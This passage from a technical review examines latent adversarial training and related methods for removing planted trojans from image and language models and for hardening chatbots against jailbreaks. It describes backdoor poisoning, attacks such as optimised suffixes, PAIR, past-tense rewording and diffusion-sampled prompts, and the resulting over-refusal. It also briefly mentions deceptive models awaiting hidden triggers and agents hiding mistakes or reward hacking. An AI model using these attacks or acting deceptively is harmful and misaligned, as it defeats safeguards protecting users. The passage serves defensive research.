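In all three experiments, Casper and colleagues first planted eight trojans in a pretrained model by training it further on poisoned data. They then trained the model on clean data, which contained none of the triggers, using LAT, adversarial training or random perturbations of the activations. The random perturbations had the same norm as those in LAT, which helps separate the effect of the adversarial search from that of added noise.

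They ran each method with several budgets and tested the model at several points during training. Each test gave a pair of scores, one for clean performance and one for robustness to held-out attacks or trojans. The Pareto frontier consists of the models that no other model beats on both scores. For the two classification tasks, Casper and colleagues compared the methods by the area under this frontier:

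| Task | Failures tested | How much more LAT improved the area than adversarial training did |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet classification | 18 held-out image attacks | 68% |
| ImageNet classification | Trojans set off by an added patch | 68% |
| ImageNet classification | Trojans set off by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | Adversarial texts written by people | 1.1% |
| Detecting descriptions of injury | Memorised sentences with wrong labels | 1.0% |

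These percentages compare LAT's improvement with that of adversarial training. If adversarial training increased the area by 10 units, a figure of 68% means that LAT increased it by 16.8. It does not mean that accuracy rose by 68 percentage points. If adversarial training's improvement was very small, LAT's was small too.

The frontier also includes only the settings that turned out best on the held-out failures. A developer facing unforeseen failures would have to choose a budget and a stopping point without those scores. This matters more for LAT, which Casper and colleagues found less predictable and harder to configure than adversarial training.

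### Image classification

For ImageNet, Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-50. Four trojans responded to a 64-by-64-pixel patch, and four to a feature that some photographs already contained. Each trigger made the network give a particular wrong label, chosen at random. The second stage was one pass through the clean ImageNet training images.

The 18 held-out attacks came from a suite of 20 that Kaufmann and colleagues published in 2019. Casper and colleagues left out PGD and the one-step pixel attack because these two were too similar to the attacks used in adversarial training. LAT produced every model on the frontiers for the held-out attacks and for both kinds of trojan.

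LAT led on the held-out attacks partly because adversarial training did badly. In most adversarial training runs, most of the models were less robust to these attacks than before the training. But Kaufmann and colleagues had found that adversarial training could improve robustness to their attacks, and it did in some of the runs here. On OM-ImageNet, a classifier with ordinary adversarial training got about half of the images right under snow and Gabor noise, without having trained on either. One pass through the data may be too little for ordinary adversarial training to work well, which would bias the comparison towards LAT.

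LAT perturbed the activations that come out of the last convolutional block. After that point, a ResNet-50 only averages each feature over the image and applies one linear layer. Let $h$ be the averaged features, $w_y$ the weights for the correct class and $w_j$ those for a rival class. If a perturbation can move $h$ by a distance of up to $r$, and we leave aside clipping and the constant terms, the correct class's smallest lead over the rival is

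$$(w_y-w_j)^\top h \;-\; r\,\|w_y-w_j\|_2$$

Keeping this positive means keeping the features more than $r$ from the boundary between the two classes. LAT on this network is therefore close to training for a safety margin in the final features. That may well be useful, but it differs from the explanation that perturbations activate hidden circuitry, because almost no circuitry follows this layer. The attack could still strengthen a feature that a trojan uses, and the network could learn to give that feature less weight. Jermyn had advised against perturbing layers this close to the output.

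The two kinds of trojan gave very different results. LAT barely improved on adversarial training for natural-feature trojans. These are closer to on-manifold failures than patch trojans are, because natural features appear in ordinary photographs and a pasted patch is an artificial addition.

Another possible explanation is the clean training data. Ordinary ImageNet photographs presumably include the natural features with correct labels, so any training on them would teach the network not to associate those features with the trojans' labels. All the methods would then remove much of the natural-feature trojans, leaving little room for a difference between methods. The photographs contain no pasted patches, so the choice of perturbation matters more for patch trojans.

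### Human-written attacks on a text classifier

The text experiment used DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer encoder, to detect descriptions of people being injured. Ziegler and colleagues created the data in 2022 to study how reliable a classifier could become when mistakes have serious consequences. Their test sets include texts that people wrote to fool such classifiers. These texts are a good substitute for failures in real use because people had to write them in ordinary language.

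Each trojan was a single sentence with the wrong label, repeated 250 times in the training data. One described a robot doctor healing somebody and was labelled "injurious". These trojans test whether training can remove a memorised mistake, which differs somewhat from removing a hidden trigger that changes the answer to many different inputs.

Casper and colleagues scored the classifiers by ROC-AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen injurious text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. LAT, which perturbed the third layer, did best among models that balanced clean and robust performance fairly evenly, but adversarial training or random perturbations did better at other points on the trade-off between the two. LAT's overall advantage was only about 1% for both the human-written attacks and the trojans.

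Together with the ImageNet results, this suggests that LAT's advantage is largest for artificial changes to an input and nearly disappears for inputs that occur in real data. The manifold account would predict this if most perturbations of activations lead off the manifold. A classifier would then learn to ignore unusual activations, but a cleverly worded description of an injury may produce quite normal activations that fall on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

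But the comparison is too indirect to establish this. In the text experiment, "adversarial training" meant perturbing the token embeddings, which Casper and colleagues describe as the model's first latent state. The 1.1% therefore comes from comparing perturbations at two depths of the same network, while the 68% comes from comparing perturbed activations with perturbed pixels. Two similar methods could differ by 1% whether both help a great deal or both do almost nothing. ROC-AUC also cannot exceed 1, so a classifier that starts with a high score has little room to improve.

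The result gives little reason to expect large gains from LAT against realistic text. But it does not show that perturbing activations works less well against such text than searching for real inputs, because neither method in this experiment trained on adversarial text. A better test would compare LAT with training on adversarial sentences, using the same clean data.

### Text generation and entrenched trojans

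Casper and colleagues ran the text-generation experiment with Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on two datasets. Anthropic-HH contains pairs of chatbot responses in which people preferred one to the other. BeaverTails contains responses labelled harmful or harmless.

In each case, they first trained the model on 10,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, to simulate a model that has picked up bad behaviour from web text. In the same stage, they planted the trojans, each of which paired a keyword, such as "alpha" or "bravo", with a nonsensical sentence and appeared in 25 examples. Then they trained the model on 10,000 desirable examples, perturbing the fourth of its 32 layers for LAT and the token embeddings for adversarial training.

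Casper and colleagues measured the model's loss on desirable text, undesirable text and the trojan sentences. A good method would keep the loss low on desirable text and raise it on the other two. On BeaverTails, LAT combined low loss on harmless text with high loss on harmful text better than adversarial training did. On Anthropic-HH, the results for all the methods fell roughly on one line, so no method separated preferred from rejected responses better than another. Casper and colleagues think the two kinds of response were too similar.

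LAT removed trojans better than adversarial training on Anthropic-HH but worse on BeaverTails, even though the eight trojans were identical. So the data used for clean training affected which method was better at removing a behaviour unrelated to those data. This is a serious problem for a method meant to deal with unknown failures, because a developer who did not know about the trojan could not check which method worked better.

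Some runs made the trojans more entrenched, meaning that the loss on the trojan sentences fell during clean training. This happened with LAT, adversarial training and random perturbations, so it doesn't require an adversarial search. It depended on the settings and on when training stopped. Casper and colleagues note that Hubinger and colleagues (2024) found another case of adversarial training entrenching a trojan in a language model.

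Loss is also an indirect measure of behaviour. A trojan sentence can become much less probable and still be the model's most probable response to the keyword. A model with a higher loss on particular harmful responses could still give a harmful answer in different words instead of refusing. Casper and colleagues did not test the models against jailbreaks.

Casper and colleagues conclude that LAT usually improves both clean performance and robustness to novel attacks compared with adversarial training. This fits most of the frontiers, but the large gains came from ImageNet, where adversarial training was a weak baseline. The language-model experiments support the more modest claim that perturbing a hidden layer can work better than perturbing embeddings if the developer finds suitable settings.

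### Choosing the layer and the budget

Casper and colleagues tried perturbing different layers and kept those that gave good clean and robust performance. For DeBERTa, they set the perturbation budget to a fixed proportion of activation size to make the layers comparable, and averaged three training runs for each layer. Most early layers worked fairly well, and the third worked best.

They describe this as the same experiment as the one with human-written attacks, so those attacks seem to have influenced the choice of layer. If so, LAT had a small advantage over embedding-space training, which always perturbs the same place. The final difference was only 1.1%, so even slightly fitting the choice of layer to these attacks could matter. The attacks would also have influenced the method's design, even though they weren't used in training.

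Casper and colleagues chose an early layer in their encoder and a very late one in their image classifier as the best layers to perturb. For robustness, Altinisik and colleagues would instead recommend the last layer in encoders and early layers in image classifiers.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if we consider clean performance. Altinisik and colleagues expect perturbations to stay closer to the manifold, and so to harm accuracy less, at the layers Casper and colleagues chose for these two models. A search for layers that score well on both clean and robust performance might therefore favour those layers. But by the same reasoning, perturbations should leave the manifold more often at the early layer that worked best in Llama-2, so the pattern does not hold for all three models. The two groups also studied different networks and attacks.

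The budget is even harder to choose. Anyone can look at an image after each pixel has changed by 8 brightness levels and see whether it still shows a dog, but Casper and colleagues acknowledge that the size of a perturbation to activations is difficult to interpret or to set in a principled way. If a perturbation turns the internal representation of a harmless sentence into that of a sentence about an injury, nobody will notice, and LAT will still train the classifier to answer "harmless".

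## Does perturbing activations or embeddings protect language models against natural-language attacks?

Perturbing a chatbot's embeddings or activations during training protects it well against attacks that append optimised strings or scramble a request's text. It usually helps against requests that another language model has rewritten in ordinary prose, though less reliably. It barely helps against large numbers of plausible prompts sampled from a generative model. Training on sampled prompts helps against these attacks, but the main evidence comes from a test that used the same generator as the training.

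### Attacks that aim for a harmful answer

The untargeted attack that Casper and colleagues used is wasteful for a chatbot, since a perturbation that turns a refusal into gibberish raises the loss without doing any harm. Newer methods aim for a specific harmful answer. Each training example consists of a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $y^-$ and a refusal $y^+$. The attack searches for

$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\; \log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta)$$

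where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives an answer, and $x+\delta$ stands for the request with its embeddings or activations perturbed. Training then minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^-\mid x+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y^+\mid x+\delta^*)\big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]$$

The first term makes the harmful answer less likely under the perturbation, and the second makes the refusal more likely. The last term trains the model to give good answers $a$ to ordinary requests $u$. Without it, the model could do well on this objective by refusing everything.

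In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) apply this objective to the embeddings and call the method continuous adversarial training (CAT). Its main attraction is that it requires little computation. Producing one adversarial example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on optimised suffixes (strings of tokens appended to a request).

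Sheshadri and colleagues' targeted LAT applies the same idea to activations. The attack perturbs four layers spread evenly through the network, each with its own budget, and only at the positions of the request. In their jailbreak experiments, they added LAT to refusal training and embedding perturbations. Untargeted LAT did about as well as targeted LAT against some attacks and much worse against others.

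### Optimised strings and rewritten requests

CAT transferred well from perturbed embeddings to optimised suffixes. Xhonneux and colleagues found that it cut the suffix attack's success rate on Mistral-7B from 87.5% to 17.5%. It did much less against PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request in ordinary prose, using the chatbot's replies to improve it. PAIR's success rate fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral-7B and stayed at 40% on Phi-3-mini, a smaller model.

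The weakness does not seem inherent to perturbing embeddings. CAPO, a variant, uses the same kind of perturbation but a different loss, which compares the model's answers with those of the original model. It reduced PAIR's success rate on Phi-3-mini to zero.

Three studies have tested LAT versions of Llama-3-8B against PAIR. PAIR's success rate fell from 8.9% to 3.3% in the tests of Sheshadri and colleagues, from 67.5% to 20% in *MixAT* (2025), and from 30% to 15% in the study by Hu and colleagues. The starting rates differ because the studies used different requests and automatic judges. But the success rate fell by at least half in each study, which is fairly good evidence that LAT transfers to rewritten requests. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test embedding perturbations alone on this model, so their result doesn't show how much of the drop came from LAT rather than CAT-style training.

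### Learning the phrasing instead of the content

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed one reason protection might not carry over to new wordings. Datasets of harmful requests consist mostly of commands. When the researchers chatted with R2D2 and their own models, the models refused commands but answered the same requests phrased as polite questions, whether or not the request was harmful. R2D2 refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?"

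The models had apparently learned to recognise the grammar of the training requests as well as their content. A small perturbation is unlikely to correct this, because every perturbed example still starts from a command. But CAT did not make polite harmful requests more successful. On Mistral-7B, their success rate fell from 42.5% to 15% after CAT.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found a larger gap. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 23% of direct requests, but to 98% when they put the request in the past tense and allowed 20 attempts. The extra attempts account for some of the increase, and under a second automatic judge the rate rose only from 21% to 56%. Still, training against optimised suffixes had not taught the model to refuse the same request in a different tense.

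They did not test models trained with CAT or LAT. The only direct evidence about LAT is anecdotal. Sheshadri and colleagues broke their own LAT version of Llama-3-8B by hand, by presenting a harmful request as a question about history.

Developers can easily close such a gap once they know about it, but covering wordings that nobody has thought of is harder. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but the model's refusal rate on borderline harmless requests rose from 3% to 22%. When these refusals made up 2% of the mixture, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the borderline requests.

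### Perturbing paraphrases

*MixAT* widens the coverage by perturbing paraphrases as well as the original requests. Its set of allowed inputs is

$$\{\,x'+\delta \;:\; x'\in R(x),\; \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

where $R(x)$ contains paraphrases of the request that use one of 40 persuasion strategies. On average, half of the training batches use paraphrases and half use plain requests, with embedding perturbations on both. The results on Llama-3-8B were as follows:

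| Training | Persuasive paraphrases | PAIR | Optimised suffixes | At least one attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 45% | 67.5% | 47.5% | 90% |
| CAT | 30% | 70% | 7.5% | 82.5% |
| LAT | 22.5% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Paraphrases only | 2.5% | 22.5% | 52.5% | 70% |
| MixAT | 0% | 2.5% | 22.5% | 25% |

The last column gives the share of requests for which at least one tested attack worked, including attacks not listed here. Training on paraphrases alone protected against paraphrase attacks but not suffix attacks, much as on-manifold training on images gave no protection against pixel attacks. Combining paraphrases with perturbations protected against both. Perturbing the paraphrases themselves worked better than training on paraphrases and perturbations separately, which left 37.5% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack.

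The test used only 40 requests, so MixAT's overall lead over LAT is six requests. The LAT figures come from a model that Sheshadri and colleagues released. When the MixAT researchers trained their own LAT model with the public code, at least one attack worked on 67.5% of requests, which suggests that LAT depends heavily on its settings.

### Sampling prompts from a diffusion language model

A fixed set of paraphrases still covers only a small part of what people might write, so it leaves much of the gap Hu and colleagues identified between the empirical robust risk, which training reduces, and the population robust risk, which matters when the model is used.

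To narrow the gap, they want to draw prompts from the distribution of text that precedes harmful answers. This can be done by first choosing a harmful answer $y^-$ and then sampling a prompt $x$ that would plausibly have led to it. An ordinary chatbot is poorly suited to the second step because it generates text from left to right, from prompt to answer. A diffusion language model learns to fill in missing tokens anywhere in a text, so it can start with the answer and fill in the prompt.

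Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a pretrained diffusion model called LLaDA. For each of about 100 kinds of harmful behaviour, they sampled 1,000 prompts and kept the 16 that were most effective at getting harmful answers from the model they were about to train. They then applied CAT to these prompts, minimising

$$\mathbb{E}_{\,y^-\sim D,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y^-)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\; L_{\text{adv}}(x+\delta,\,y^-,\,y^+)\Big]+\lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

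Here $D$ is a dataset of harmful answers, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's distribution, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the pair of terms that discourage the harmful answer and encourage refusal. The last term, with weight $\lambda$, penalises the model for answering ordinary requests differently from how it did before training.

The sampling is meant to keep the starting prompts close to real text, but nothing keeps the perturbed embeddings close to it. Hu and colleagues set the perturbation radius to 10 million, so in effect only the number of attack steps limits the perturbation. DAT therefore approximately restricts the prompts to the data manifold but leaves the perturbations around them almost unrestricted.

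They support the sampling with a bound:

$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\;\le\; 2M\varepsilon$$

Here $R_{\text{pop}}$ is the robust risk on real prompts for harmful answers, $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same risk on sampled prompts, and $M$ is the maximum size of the loss. The quantity $\varepsilon$ is the total variation distance between real and sampled prompts for a given answer, averaged over harmful answers. If the diffusion model imitates real prompts well, a language model that is robust to sampled prompts will also be robust to real ones.

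The bound gives little assurance about the actual training. Hu and colleagues do not measure $\varepsilon$, and if it were 1, the bound would be $2M$, which holds for any two risks between $-M$ and $M$. Filtering also moves the training prompts away from the sampled distribution. Keeping only the most effective 1.6% of a distribution shifts it by a total variation distance of about 0.98. Even with a perfect diffusion model, the bound for the filtered prompts would be about $1.97M$, barely below the trivial $2M$.

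### What the sampled prompts improved

Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful requests from a different dataset. The random-variation attack tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, changed capitals and altered characters. The sampled-prompt attack uses a diffusion model to write prompts for the desired answer. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-3-8B, followed by compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless requests used to detect excessive refusal.

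| Training | Optimised suffix | Random text variation | PAIR | Diffusion-sampled prompts | Best of all attacks | XSTest compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None added | 39% | 99% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 0% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 0% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| MixAT with suffixes | 4% | 2% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Sampled prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 13% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
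| DAT | 8% | 0% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

LAT completely stopped attacks that randomly vary the text but did almost nothing against sampled prompts. Training on sampled prompts without perturbations had nearly the opposite effect. Only DAT did reasonably well against both. The same was true on Qwen2.5-14B, where at least one attack worked on 18% of requests after DAT, 75% after MixAT and 93% after CAT.

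The sampled-prompt attack looks stronger than it would in a single try because it has a pool of 1,024 prompts and needs only one to work, while PAIR gets 20 steps. A model that failed independently on 0.3% of prompts would have about a 95% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 attempts. But the random-variation attack also gets 1,000 attempts and never succeeded against LAT, so LAT is weaker against plausible new prompts than against scrambled ones.

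The comparison between DAT and the other methods is less fair, because the same sampling method produced both DAT's training prompts and the attack it did best against. The test requests were different, so DAT generalised to new topics. But it may have learned to recognise how a diffusion model phrases prompts, just as R2D2 learned to recognise commands.

None of these methods trained on PAIR, so it is a better test of transfer to natural language. Training on sampled prompts without perturbations protected against it no better than CAT or LAT. PAIR succeeded on 8% of requests against DAT and 3% against MixAT, a difference of five requests. On Qwen2.5-14B the order reversed, with no successes against DAT and 2% against MixAT. In the earlier MixAT experiments, too, plausible prompts alone and LAT alone protected about equally well against PAIR, and combining prompts with perturbations worked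 better. These results don't show that prompts from a diffusion model are better for this purpose than paraphrases.

MixAT may fail on sampled prompts because it had never trained on prompts from the generator used in the test. This is a simpler explanation than the one Hu and colleagues suggest, which is that MixAT trains on attacks tailored to one model, such as optimised suffixes. Their suggestion explains little, because suffixes made up only about a tenth of the training examples in the version they tested. Nearly half were persuasive paraphrases, which use general strategies and are not optimised against a particular model.

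The paper's five test attacks were optimised suffixes, PAIR, random variation, sampled prompts and repeated sampling of answers to the original request. They did not include the past-tense and translated requests that motivate the paper, so it is still unclear whether DAT closes the gap that Andriushchenko and Flammarion found.

### Natural prompts or effective ones?

Hu and colleagues ran two further experiments to test whether approximating the data distribution better improves robustness. In the first, they increased the number of sampled prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16, and the sampled-prompt attack's success rate fell from 54% to 22%. In their main comparison, the rate with 16 prompts was 32%, so differences of up to ten points between their experiments may not mean much. The downward trend is still fairly convincing evidence that variety helps against this attack.

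In the second, they trained one model on the 16 most effective of the 1,000 prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. With compliance held equal, the model trained on the most effective prompts withstood 78% of the attacks, and the other withstood 39%. Hu and colleagues conclude that prompts must come from what they call the high-likelihood manifold of natural attacks.

But the likelihood they used is $p_\theta(y^-\mid x)$, the probability that the target model gives the harmful answer, not the probability that someone would write the prompt. An awkward sentence would score highly if it got a harmful answer. Both sets of prompts also came from the same diffusion model, so there is no reason to think the first set was more natural. The experiment shows that training on prompts that already get harmful answers is better than training on ones that don't, much as adversarial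 changes to an image's latent code helped more than random ones.

Attacks on other models give better evidence that the prompts reflect something general. Prompts sampled to attack Llama-3-8B also worked on five other models, more often than optimised suffixes or random variations did. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, adds that prompts sampled this way have low perplexity, meaning that a language model assigns the text high probability. They are therefore much more like ordinary writing than optimised suffixes are, although a fluent prompt may still be one that no user would think of.

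### Why embedding perturbations help against token attacks

It is not obvious why training on perturbed embeddings should protect against attacks made of real tokens, but Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under suffix attacks. However, their significance figure implies that they compared only about four models.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give a theoretical explanation for a much simpler model. Its prompt is a list of $N$ numerical examples of a linear function, followed by a new input, and the model has to predict the output. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples by up to $\epsilon$. At test time, an attacker instead changes the last $m$ examples themselves by up to $\rho$, which plays the role of an adversarial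 suffix. For a linear transformer trained on a closely related objective, they prove that the robust error is at most

$$O\!\left(\frac{(1+m\rho^2/N^2)\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\epsilon^4}\right)+O(1)$$

Here the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest. If the singular values stay the same, a larger $\epsilon$ makes the first term smaller, so perturbing embeddings more strongly in training lowers the upper bound on the damage that changed inputs can do. But the embedding matrix is also trained, so its singular values may change with $\epsilon$.

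Their formula also suggests that the protection comes from the trained model's predictions shrinking towards zero as $\epsilon$ grows, when the embedding matrix is fixed. A model that always predicts zero is unaffected by any change in its examples, but it is also useless. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is refusing every request. The guarantee does not rule out such a model, because the bound's $O(1)$ term does not shrink however large $\epsilon$ becomes.

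The theory covers attacks that change the end of a prompt by a limited amount, but not attacks that reword it completely. This fits the experiments, where CAT protected models more consistently against optimised strings than against rewritten requests.

### How much of the protection is extra refusal?

Every adversarially trained version of Llama-3-8B in the comparison by Hu and colleagues complied with fewer harmless requests. On XSTest, compliance fell from 66.0% to 46.4% with both DAT and CAT, and to 44.4% with LAT. Without perturbations, the sampled prompts lowered compliance only to 53.6%, so they did not cause the whole drop. *MixAT* reports a larger drop on the same kind of test, from 98% to 40%, though its starting figure suggests it scored the answers differently.

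Common tests of ability can miss this drawback. DAT left Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, almost unchanged at 63.9%. Xhonneux and colleagues explain that researchers usually run such tests without chat formatting, so a model may score well and still refuse the same questions in a chat.

The quality of the answers can suffer too. Fu and Wang compared models' answers with those of an older reference model. Mistral-7B's answers won 91.0% of the comparisons before CAT and only 15.8% afterwards. CAT cut PAIR's success from 56% to 12.2%, but it made ordinary answers too much worse to be a practical defence.

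Their proposed penalty on uneven singular values in the embedding matrix raised the win rate to 29.1% on Mistral-7B but lowered it from 45.7% to 29.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. They also gave the adversarial loss a weight of 0.1 in the new method and 0.5 in ordinary CAT. The smaller weight could account for much of the improvement on Mistral-7B, especially since changing the penalty's strength made little difference.

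Concentrating on the hardest training examples can also lead to more refusals. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, replace the average adversarial loss with

$$(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log \mathbb{E}\!\left[\exp\!\left(\frac{L}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right]$$

This is close to the ordinary average when $\lambda+\kappa$ is large, but the examples with the highest loss $L$ dominate when it is small. The method, WARDEN, adjusts $\lambda$ during training. On Mistral-7B, it reduced average attack success from CAT's 10.0% to 5.6%. On Llama-3-8B, one version reduced average attack success to zero, but the model then answered only 65% of a set of simple harmless queries.

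WARDEN gives more weight to some training prompts but adds no new ones, so it does not address the gap that Hu and colleagues describe. Zhang and colleagues tested direct requests, human-written jailbreaks and two automated attacks, but they did not test PAIR or diffusion-sampled prompts.

Comparing methods at the same level of compliance is the fairest way to tell better judgement from extra refusal. Hu and colleagues did this for sampled prompts and found that DAT was more robust than CAT and MixAT at every level. But when DAT's compliance was close to the original model's, it was only about as robust as the earlier methods were in the main comparison, where they stopped at most 23% of these attacks. DAT's large gains therefore came with a substantial loss of helpfulness, and they were measured on an attack that resembles its training data.

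### Failures without an attacker

LAT was originally meant to prevent failures that nobody foresees, but in jailbreak tests someone is deliberately seeking a harmful answer. Of the failures Sheshadri and colleagues tested, trojans with unknown triggers are the closest to unforeseen ones. They used five language models that gave harmful answers whenever a request contained a secret phrase. They trained them using harmful and harmless answers to other requests, without the phrase, and had a separate model score the safety of the results.

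Ordinary preference training, which teaches a model to prefer one answer to another, did little to remove the trojans. In one model, it raised the average score with the trigger from −10.1 to −4.3, while adding LAT raised it to 2.5. That model scored 4.0 without the trigger, so some of the trojan's effect remained. In another model, LAT brought the score with the trigger only to about zero, compared with 3.9 without the trigger. These results are much clearer than the mixed ones from untargeted LAT, probably because the attack targeted a particular kind of harmful answer.

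Targeted LAT also made it harder for a model to relearn knowledge that training had suppressed, although most of it was still recoverable. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to forget potentially dangerous biology and cybersecurity knowledge, then repeatedly retrained them on two of the deleted examples. The retraining recovered an average of 75% of the lost score in models trained without LAT and 60% in models trained with it.

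Misconduct by an AI agent on an ordinary task differs from both jailbreaks and these trojans. An agent that hides a mistake or breaks a rule to finish its work may have received a harmless instruction, so teaching it to refuse would be the wrong remedy. Targeted LAT could in principle use pairs of good and bad conduct on the same task, with the attack pushing the model towards the bad conduct. But a developer would have to know what the bad conduct looks like, and the right behaviour, unlike a refusal, would vary from task to task. Success against jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence that the method would work here. The drop in reward hacking that Tamber and colleagues found is more relevant evidence, but perturbed embeddings were only one part of their training.

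## Should latent perturbations be limited to activations that real text produces?

Latent perturbations probably shouldn't be limited entirely to activations that real text produces. Searching only realistic activations should waste less training, but it can miss the rare states behind unforeseen failures, which latent adversarial training (LAT) was meant to fix. Researchers have trained models with one partial restriction, in which the perturbation only removes a single direction found from real prompts. This protected models about as well as unrestricted LAT. Researchers have used closer approximations to the manifold only to attack or steer models, so much of the argument on both sides is untested.

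### The containment argument

Let $R$ be the set of reachable activations at some layer, and let $A$ be the set of activations that the adversarial search covers. As before, $f$ is the part of the model up to that layer and $g$ is the rest. Suppose $g$ behaves acceptably at every point in $A$. Then

$$R \subseteq A \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; g(f(x)) \text{ is acceptable for every prompt } x$$

because $f(x)$ is in $R$ and therefore in $A$. This extends the earlier argument about one unknown trigger to all prompts at once.

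It is hard to find a set $A$ that contains $R$ but still lets a useful model succeed. The whole activation space contains $R$, but Jermyn pointed out that an unrestricted adversary would always win. Another problem is that *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* counts both honest mistakes and failures to do anything interesting as "acceptable", so a model that refuses every request would pass. The argument gives no reason to expect a better model.

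One reply in the discussion under *Latent Adversarial Training* suggests deriving the limit from the model's weights. If each layer can stretch its input by at most a known factor, the product of these factors limits how much larger than the input any activation can be. This bound would cover every reachable activation without relying on a sample of text, but it would be very loose. If each of 15 layers could double the size of its input, the bound would be 32,768 times the size of the input, which would probably let the adversary win every time.

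### Why a norm ball does not contain the reachable activations

In practice, LAT searches a ball around the activations of each training prompt $x_i$:

$$A=\bigcup_i\,\{\,h:\|h-f(x_i)\|_2\le\epsilon\,\}$$

Bounding latent perturbations by a radius was still common in 2026. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) uses a radius of 2 at four layers to train models not to leak protected information. The LAT baseline in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses a radius of 6 at the embeddings and three later layers.

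A prompt unlike every training prompt can have activations outside all of these balls. The high success rate of diffusion-sampled prompts against LAT suggests that this happens, although the training may instead have failed to make the model safe inside the balls. Nobody seems to have tested which explanation is right.

Nearly every point inside the balls is also unreachable by any prompt, and enlarging the balls to include more prompts adds far more unreachable points. Llama-3-8B's activations have 4,096 coordinates, so increasing the radius from 2 to 5 multiplies a ball's volume by about $10^{1630}$. Volume overstates the problem because many directions may barely affect the output, but a larger ball still gives the attack more ways to produce failures that no prompt could cause.

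Mishra and colleagues provide some evidence that a model can resist a text attack but remain vulnerable to steering. They tested a text attack that makes the model's answer begin with the word "Here" and steering that removes the model's tendency to refuse. On 572 harmful requests, the text attack succeeded 92.8% of the time against Llama-3-8B, and steering succeeded 99.0% of the time. Against a version of the model trained with LAT, the text attack never succeeded, but steering still succeeded 91.0% of the time.

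Successes were counted by searching the answers for particular phrases, so some of the "successful" answers may have been useless, but the gap is still large. LAT stopped this text attack while leaving most of the steering failures in place, so a model can resist text attacks without having every failure in activation space removed.

### What would a restriction save?

If most latent perturbations correspond to no prompt, training with unrestricted perturbations may waste limited time and model capacity on failures that never occur. The model might also learn to refuse whenever its activations are slightly unusual, and so refuse odd but harmless requests.

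This is plausible, but no user can produce an unreachable activation, so training the model to refuse there can cause needless refusals only by changing weights that also affect reachable activations. In the earlier example with two inputs, training off the manifold reduced the weight on an uninformative input without reducing accuracy.

Perturbations can cause needless refusals more directly when they reach activations that real text does produce. Suppose the activations of a harmful request and a harmless request with similar wording are 3 apart, and the perturbation budget is 4. The attack can then move the harmful request's activations to those of the harmless one, where training still teaches the model to refuse. Restricting the attack to the manifold would not prevent this, and might make it happen more often. Restricted LAT, like on-manifold attacks on images, therefore needs some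 check that the original answer, here a refusal, is still right.

Existing measurements do not settle how much LAT increases refusals, let alone how much of the increase comes from unreachable activations. Hu and colleagues found that compliance with harmless XSTest requests fell by about a third after LAT. In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) report compliance of 97.2% before LAT and 98.0% after it. They averaged the verdicts of three models trained to judge whether an answer is safe, and these models may not be good at noticing refusals. They also found that LAT lowered the score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality, from 7.24 to 6.54.

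### The reachable states that a sample of text leaves out

The main objection to restricting perturbations also applies to strict activation clipping. Researchers can only estimate the manifold from the text they have, which produces typical activations, but the containment argument needs all reachable ones. For example, no sample of text would have contained the factors of RSA-2048 when nobody knew them, so an adversary limited to typical activations would never trigger a behavior that depends on seeing them.

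*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that a deceptive model could wait for an input with a property that nobody knows to be possible. Nobody could then tell whether real text can produce the triggered activations, or decide whether to include them in the search.

A perfect restriction would also remove LAT's main advantage. An adversary limited to activations that some prompt produces would in effect be choosing a prompt, so training would again depend on a search through text. Rounding each perturbed activation to the nearest real one would not help much either. Mishra and colleagues rebuilt prompts token by token from steered activations, choosing the closest match each time. They usually recovered the original prompt, and the model then behaved as if it had not been steered. Their search considered only prompts of the original length, so a longer prompt might have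 matched better.

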